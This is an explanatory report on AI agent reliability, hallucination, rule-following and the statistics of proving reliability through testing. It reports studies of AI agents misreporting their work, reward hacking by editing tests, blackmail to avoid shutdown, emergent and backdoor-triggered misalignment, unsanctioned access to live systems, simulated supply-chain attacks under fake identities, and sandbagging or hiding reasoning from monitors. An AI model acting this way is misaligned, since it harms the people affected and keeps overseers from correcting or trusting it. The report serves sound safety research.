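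*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from another company, scored 92.4% in December 2026. The questions and scoring differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not form a trend. But 92.4% is well below the level at which users could stop checking a model's answers.

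### Abstention in 2026

Models can now abstain far more than GPT-4 did. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% condition matters because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

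How impressive a 4.2% hallucination rate is depends on its denominator. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 4.2% of all questions would be about four wrong answers, while 4.2% of the questions it did not get right would be about two. In either case, the model would have declined more than 90% of the questions it did not get right. A model that got 90 right could also give four wrong answers while declining only six of the other ten questions. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and abstention rates.

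Whether a model recognizes that it can't answer also depends on the kind of question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four older or smaller models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its stability score has a maximum of 1 and gives more weight to responses to the most heavily altered questions. The models scored 0.92 to 0.95 when a question lacked necessary information and 0.78 to 0.90 when it contained made-up evidence, since they usually declined to answer. They scored only 0.66 to 0.77 on questions at the limits of what can be known, mostly because they accepted impossible premises. These models seem to detect missing information more easily than a false assumption built into a question.

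Wrong answers also get past people whose job is to check them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Much of the increase may come from more lawyers using AI and more people looking for invented citations, so it does not show that models hallucinate more. But because lawyers miss errors too, lack of expertise is probably not the only reason the participants missed errors in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

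### Models' reports on their own work

An agent that works for days usually reports back in a document, and a busy reader may read only that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI compared such reports with what the agents had done. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After adjustments for slower training and improvements outside the task's scope, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

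Both models' write-ups implied success. When progress stalled, the models had repeated almost identical training runs, and reporting only the best of such runs makes a useless method look better than it is. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on.

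The models wrote in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate the scores, so lack of information does not explain why the final report left this out. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). A measure of calibration could therefore miss the problem, because the assessment in the transcripts was accurate. Epoch AI leaves open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. This was one task with a handful of models, so it can't show how common such reports are. The newer GPT-6 Astra did something similar, though. It scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, which its training data probably included, but did not mention the source.

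*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what makes research publishable, which is a failure of self-assessment even when every reported number is correct.

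EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026) reported on a larger sample of 135 papers written by AI agents. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 (84%), and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. Checking the finished paper may not be enough to find such defects, because in Epoch AI's test the clearest evidence of the reruns was in the transcripts.

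## Whether capable models keep to instructions and limits

In Epoch AI's test, the agents noted in their transcripts that repeating training runs would inflate the scores, but repeated them anyway. A model can have the relevant information and the skill to use it and still not do what people asked, so steerability is a separate property from skill. A skilled but poorly steered agent might book the right flight with a credit card it had no permission to use.

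### Three ways to break an instruction

An agent may misunderstand its task. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. Clearer wording usually helps, and greater capability should too.

An agent may also understand an instruction and later fail to apply it. Suppose a user starts by forbidding emails to anyone outside the company, and the agent then reads hundreds of pages of search results. The instruction is now a tiny part of the model's input and may have little effect on the next token. Some scaffolds save space by replacing older text with a summary, and if the summary omits the limit, the model can't follow it. Longer tasks increase the risk because the agent has to obey the limit at every step where it applies.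 If an agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the limit at each of these steps, it will break it at least once in about 39% of runs with 500 such steps.

Finally, an agent may keep track of a limit but break it anyway because the limit keeps it from finishing a task. More skill doesn't necessarily help and can even make the problem worse, since a more skilled agent finds more ways around an obstacle.

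A model's action alone often doesn't reveal why it broke a limit. In the Thinkingbox insurance run, the agent granted a third payment extension just after retrieving a record of the two that the policy allowed. It could have misread the policy, lost track of it or set it aside to satisfy the customer. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows the reason, for example if the model mentions the limit there and then argues for an exception. Testers can also restate the limit more plainly and run the task again. If the violations stop, unclear wording probably contributed to them.

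### How rewards can teach rule-breaking

If the checker in reinforcement learning examines only the final result, an agent that repairs a program earns the same reward as one that edits the tests so that the broken program passes. Researchers call the second behaviour reward hacking, or reward exploitation.

Training can quickly make rare cheating common. Suppose an agent works honestly in 99% of its attempts at a hard programming task and succeeds in 20% of those. In the other 1% it edits the tests, which gets past the checker 90% of the time. If developers train the agent only on attempts that pass the checker, the share of attempts with edited tests rises to 4.3% after one round, 17% after two and 95% after five. Over those five rounds, the agent's measured success rate rises from 21% to 86%, although it has become no better at programming.

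Developers can add a monitor and count any cheating it catches as failure. If the monitor catches a share d of the cheating, cheating succeeds 0.9(1 − d) of the time. Training discourages cheating only if this rate is below the honest success rate of 20%, so the monitor has to catch more than 78% of it. If honest attempts at a task succeed only 2% of the time, the monitor has to catch about 98%. A larger penalty for detected cheating would lower these thresholds, but training would still favour any kind of cheating that the monitor misses.

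By this arithmetic, cheating should be most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's work, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This figure fits the argument but doesn't establish that reward training caused the cheating. In ShellBench, some correct runs also broke safety rules.

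A model can cheat in this way without having a hidden long-term goal. Anthropic observed in Claude Mythos Preview a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete work, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so its behavior in new ones depends on how its training carries over. Training can carry over much further than developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that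 the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The effect depended heavily on the apparent reason for the insecure code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that training on unexplained sabotage makes a generally malicious character more likely, while training on teaching examples doesn't. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained that phrase, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

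Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of an experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often normal training has this effect. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating.

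### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Good behaviour can carry over too, but not reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude handles a company's email and discovers that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Two other dilemmas tempted the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished their prediction training before Anthropic published these tests.

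Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in post-training. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model fell back on what prediction training had taught it about AI characters, partly from science fiction. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

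The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas, but training the model on them hardly reduced the misbehaviour. Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for the decision reduced it much more. The researchers obtained these responses by adding instructions about values to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training.

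| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data are the most interesting because they look least like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice and uses no tools. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

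The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. The pattern was similar in Anthropic's released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this misbehavior.

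The researchers also tried changing the model's expectations about AI characters directly. They took a model trained only on prediction and trained it further on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

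These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller model, but that training used environments meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also say a score of 0% on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

Later work gives reason for that caution. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from work inside one company, not a measured rate, but Lindsey works on the team that investigates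 such failures. It is also compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the effects of training on some data carried over well, but those of training on other data showing equally good actions did not.

### Unsanctioned actions on real systems

Agents have also broken limits outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case from October's review. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

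The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about the target, permitted actions and limits on network access might have prevented some of the cases. But it adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so better wording can't be the only defence.

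More serious incidents had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. This false information makes the incidents weaker evidence of deliberate rule-breaking. Even so, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that, as well as poor security, Anthropic blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

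Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. An automated first scan flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access. In the rest, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into a real system, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate.

One of the four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so those methods may not have generalized to hacking tests. However, the early version may not have finished its training.

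A separate test gives a better basis for estimating how often models act without permission. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were turned off. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept its code. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. The institute was uncertain how far the model recognised that real people were involved.

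### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The institute then studied this behaviour in controlled tests before the model's release, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated everything outside the agent. A supply-chain attack compromises software that a target relies on. The prompt asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and the outside software projects were not part of the task. The institute turned off OpenAI's classifiers, separate programs that block harmful hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

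Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs in UK AISI simulations, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and submitted it for review under fake identities. Sometimes it first sent in harmless contributions or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts.

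Astra took many coordinated steps towards finishing its assigned task, so this doesn't seem to be the kind of accident-like failure that Hägele and colleagues expected. It often asked for permission before attacking, and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. In other cases it justified the attack by saying that the attack would do no harm, that no rule forbade it or that there was no other way to finish the task.

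The institute then repeated the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, with a plainer statement that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Unclear limits therefore explain much, but not all, of the behaviour. With so few runs, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be from about 3% to 19%. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which the institute says could explain some of what it did.

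### Why the evidence points both ways

Other tests suggest that newer models follow rules better. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, tests agents that must follow a company's written policy while helping customers. When it came out in 2025, no model scored above 49% on the telecom tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported 97% for GPT-5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of reckless actions, down from 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

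OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same case for Astra, reporting that it stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol and was less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data. OpenAI also replayed internal coding tasks in simulation and counted serious misbehaviour. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra (0.06%) and 73 for Sol (0.13%) across the 54,218 tasks.

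So Astra had about half as many serious violations as Sol in one study and more than four times as many completed attacks in the other. Both results can be right, because the number of violations depends on more than how willing a model is to break rules:

violation rate = chance of being blocked × chance of finding a way around × chance of taking it.

Suppose an older model is blocked on 2% of ordinary tasks. When blocked, it finds a forbidden workaround 10% of the time and uses it in 60% of those cases, so it breaks a rule on 6% of blocked tasks and 0.12% of ordinary tasks. A newer model is more skilled, so it is blocked on only 0.2% of ordinary tasks. When blocked, it finds a forbidden workaround 90% of the time but uses it in only 30% of those cases, so it breaks a rule on 27% of blocked tasks and about 0.05% of ordinary tasks. The newer model is half as likely to use a forbidden workaround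 it has found and breaks rules less often in everyday work, but it is more than four times as likely to break a rule when blocked.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the three factors separately for Astra and Sol. The clarity of the rules probably also matters. A customer-service test gives the model a written policy and an acceptable way to finish each task, while the institute's original prompt left the limits vague. OpenAI was also reporting on its own model, although a company's own coding tasks are probably closer to everyday use than simulated hacking tests.

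The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to work in which an agent often runs into its limits. A low rate can also mean many incidents if a model produces enough outputs. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs, which could mean up to 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

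### Low risk because of limited capability

If skill can increase violations, it matters whether a model is safe because it keeps to its limits or because it can't do much damage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

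The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

How long the risk stays low depends on why it is low. A model can cause a catastrophe through misalignment only if it has the ability, acts against what people want, and gets past the safeguards. While it lacks the ability, the risk is small even if its alignment and the safeguards are poor. As ability grows, the risk depends more on alignment and safeguards, where the reviewers found the evidence weakest. The risk could therefore rise from one model to the next even if alignment training works no worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim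 that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

There are signs that this protection is weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

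Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low capability if the model can underperform undetected when told to, and METR based its agreement that the risk was low mainly on limited capability.

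## Measuring reliability and proving it by testing

Even when a model is not underperforming on purpose, an ordinary benchmark score is weak evidence of its reliability, because most benchmarks run each task once, under fixed conditions, and report average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure more than this, and concluded that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. How much to trust that conclusion depends on what they counted as reliability.

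### Four kinds of reliability

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at a temperature of 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. Software made some tool calls fail at random or changed the format of the results, for instance writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. After each task, the model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the transcripts, looked for rule violations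 such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rated how serious each one was.

From these results they calculated scores between 0 and 1 for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The main part of consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If all five runs succeed, p = 1 and the task scores 1. If three of the five succeed, p = 0.6 and the task scores 0.2² = 0.04. A task on which every run fails also scores 1, because the outcome is the same every time. The full consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order across runs, and on how much its costs vary.

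The other scores are simpler:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy (at most 1)

predictability = 1 − Brier score

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a safety score of 0.98. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because averaging it in would hide rare but severe harm. Their safety score can hide such harm too, since an agent that does serious harm on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99.

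Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. In the first section's imaginary example, the consistent agent A would score 1. The erratic agent B, with a 0.6 chance of success on every task, should score 0.04. With five runs per task, it would average about 0.23, because chance makes B look more consistent on some tasks than it is.

### What improved and what did not

The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives combined scores for the 15 agents. Four agents' scores show how loosely the measures are related. Calibration here is 1 minus the calibration error, and compliance is the share of tasks without a violation.

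| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | Robustness to rewording | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Least consistent outcomes | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

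Calibration and compliance improved most. Recent models, particularly Anthropic's, gave confidence estimates closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was still getting an amount of money wrong. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the table has an AUROC of 0.54, so staff who used its confidence to decide which answers to check would do little better than choosing at random.

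Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Another likely reason is that weak models fail consistently. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 17% of the time, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

The most capable agents, however, do seem to have more consistent outcomes. The four agents with accuracy above 74% scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency, and the other 11 scored between 0.55 and 0.80. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run of every task would average only about 0.49 over five runs, so the best agents mostly fail on the same tasks each time. This somewhat supports the expectation that reliability improves with capability. The evidence against it comes mainly from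 GAIA, where, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

Robustness to tool faults was close to the maximum for most models, but the test was mild. The software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If it worked as the published pseudocode shows, only about 2% of calls ended in an error that the agent had to handle. Rewording the instructions produced larger differences between models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench offers few possible actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, while a misread GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

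The predictability score partly depends on accuracy. An agent that knows its average success rate but nothing about individual tasks, and always states that average as its confidence, would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%, even though it had become no better at predicting which tasks it would complete. Some of the measured gain in overall reliability may therefore just be the gain in accuracy.

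Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might give different results. GPT-4o may misjudge safety. A temperature of 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The equal weights are also a choice. The agent with the second-highest overall reliability has the highest consistency, so a user who cared mostly about consistency would rank it first.

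An early version of the paper used an incorrect consistency formula. It gave 0 to every task whose five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The corrected formula gives four successes a score of 0.36. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the researchers say the general trend held after they corrected the formula and added newer models.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

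Measuring reliability separately may seem unnecessary if it follows from capability. A perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, and it could assign complete confidence to every answer without being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They accept that it holds for perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ as much as agents A and B do, or in how well they handle small changes to the instructions.

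They add that models will probably remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker, because a fixed job, such as handling an airline's refund requests, does not get harder when a new benchmark comes out. A model could become nearly perfect at that job while still failing at the frontier of research. Someone would still have to show that it had, and a perfect score on 26 airline tasks would be far from enough evidence.

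### Correct answers that break safety rules

An agent can also produce a correct result in an unacceptable way. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tests for this with 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges, modelled on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. A typical task has nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. On 90 of the tasks, a language model grades the result against a list of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Of the 721 criteria, 381 concern safety, such as not revealing private information.

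The November 2026 version covered 53,100 runs by 12 models, and a December revision extended it to 84,600 runs by 19 models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate in both, at 62.5%. When it attempted a task three times under the same settings, at least one attempt passed 75.1% of the time and all three passed 48.8% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 62.5% chance of passing, whatever the task, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%, so GPT-6 Astra falls between agents A and B.

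EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in the November version, 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements (9.9%) failed on safety. In the December version, 4,560 of 40,871 did (11.2%). A benchmark that graded only correctness would have counted these unsafe runs as successes.

Stronger models tended to fail less often on safety, with large exceptions. Comparing only pass rates would miss the safety difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Their pass rates were almost the same, 58.8% and 58.7%, but 4.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's correct runs failed a safety criterion, compared with 13.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

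These figures count failed criteria, not harm. On the freight task, 340 of 846 runs failed a criterion that forbids actions such as recommending a duplicate payment or an inflated invoice total. On another task, 646 of 846 runs failed because the agent's plan did not properly cover a child's school pickup. Koc and colleagues stress that nobody made a payment or left a child waiting, and that an agent can fail some safety criteria just by leaving something out.

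The strict grading also lowers the pass rates. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a group dinner, agents picked the right place in 828 of 846 runs but passed in only 220. In 518 runs, the only fault was that the agent did not name all the files that supported its choice. The user had asked for those files, so the agent failed to follow instructions, but many users would still have been satisfied with the restaurant.

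The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test, and it makes mistakes too. Human annotators checked 278 of its decisions on individual criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. That suggests many false alarms, but the 11.2% is not necessarily too high. The grader passes far more criteria than it fails, so even a small share of wrong passes could mean more missed violations than false alarms. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may also come from the grader, which judged each run only once.

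### How faulty answer keys distort the scores

Human-written answer keys contain mistakes as well. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that these errors were pervasive enough to hide real failures by models. Suppose 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A perfect model would score about 97%, but so might a model that gets some questions wrong and happens to match the faulty key on others. If developers assume that the last few percent are all errors in the key, they will stop looking for the model's remaining failures, which they need to find before claiming that it is reliable.

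Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary mathematics problems. The researchers also found previously unidentified kinds of problem on which these models consistently struggled.

A faulty answer key distorts some measures of reliability but not others. If a model gives the same correct answer five times and the key is wrong, all five runs are scored as failures. This lowers the model's accuracy and its pass^5, the estimated chance that all five runs succeed, but leaves its outcome consistency at 1. If the model was rightly confident, it now looks badly overconfident. Results on τ-bench's airline tasks fit this pattern. Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 tasks with the 26 verified ones. On the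 verified tasks, accuracy was higher for every agent, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

Faults in the test software can raise scores instead. When the same researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found three ways for an agent to find the answers. A folder that the agent could open had a file containing the correct answer, some file paths included the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the whole benchmark. Princeton reports many cases where an agent went straight to one of those copies. The researchers also found that a missing piece of software had lowered scores by making agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet.

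### How many clean runs a claim needs

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a small test can support only a weak claim about reliability. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean streak would be unlikely if p were high, so seeing one is evidence that p is low. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a streak falls to 5%:

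(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure raises the number considerably:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
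|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

An agent that passed all 26 verified τ-bench tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 11% on similar tasks. For an agent that answered all 165 GAIA questions correctly, the failure rate could be up to 1.8%. Benchmarks of this size can separate poor agents from good ones but are too small to show that a good agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

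Paying for test runs is easier than making them count as evidence. ShellBench puts the average cost of an attempt by GPT-6 Astra at $1.10, so 30,000 attempts would cost about $33,000, plus grading. A company could afford that to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, though 3 million attempts would cost $3.3 million.

Test tasks have to resemble the real work, in the right proportions. Running 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 runs, but it mostly shows how the agent does on those 100 tasks. If 1% of requests are of a kind that the agent always gets wrong, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and repeating those tasks 300 times would then not reveal the problem. To support a claim about new requests, the tester needs something closer to 30,000 different tasks drawn from actual use.

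The grader also has to catch the failures. If it catches only half of them, 30,000 runs with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms that people have to investigate. ShellBench's grader disagreed with annotators on about one decision in ten, so testers could not use it alone to establish a failure rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

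### Claims that testing cannot support

No feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets the most demanding reliability standards. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), when aircraft makers were beginning to depend on software for flight control. By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand flying continuously.

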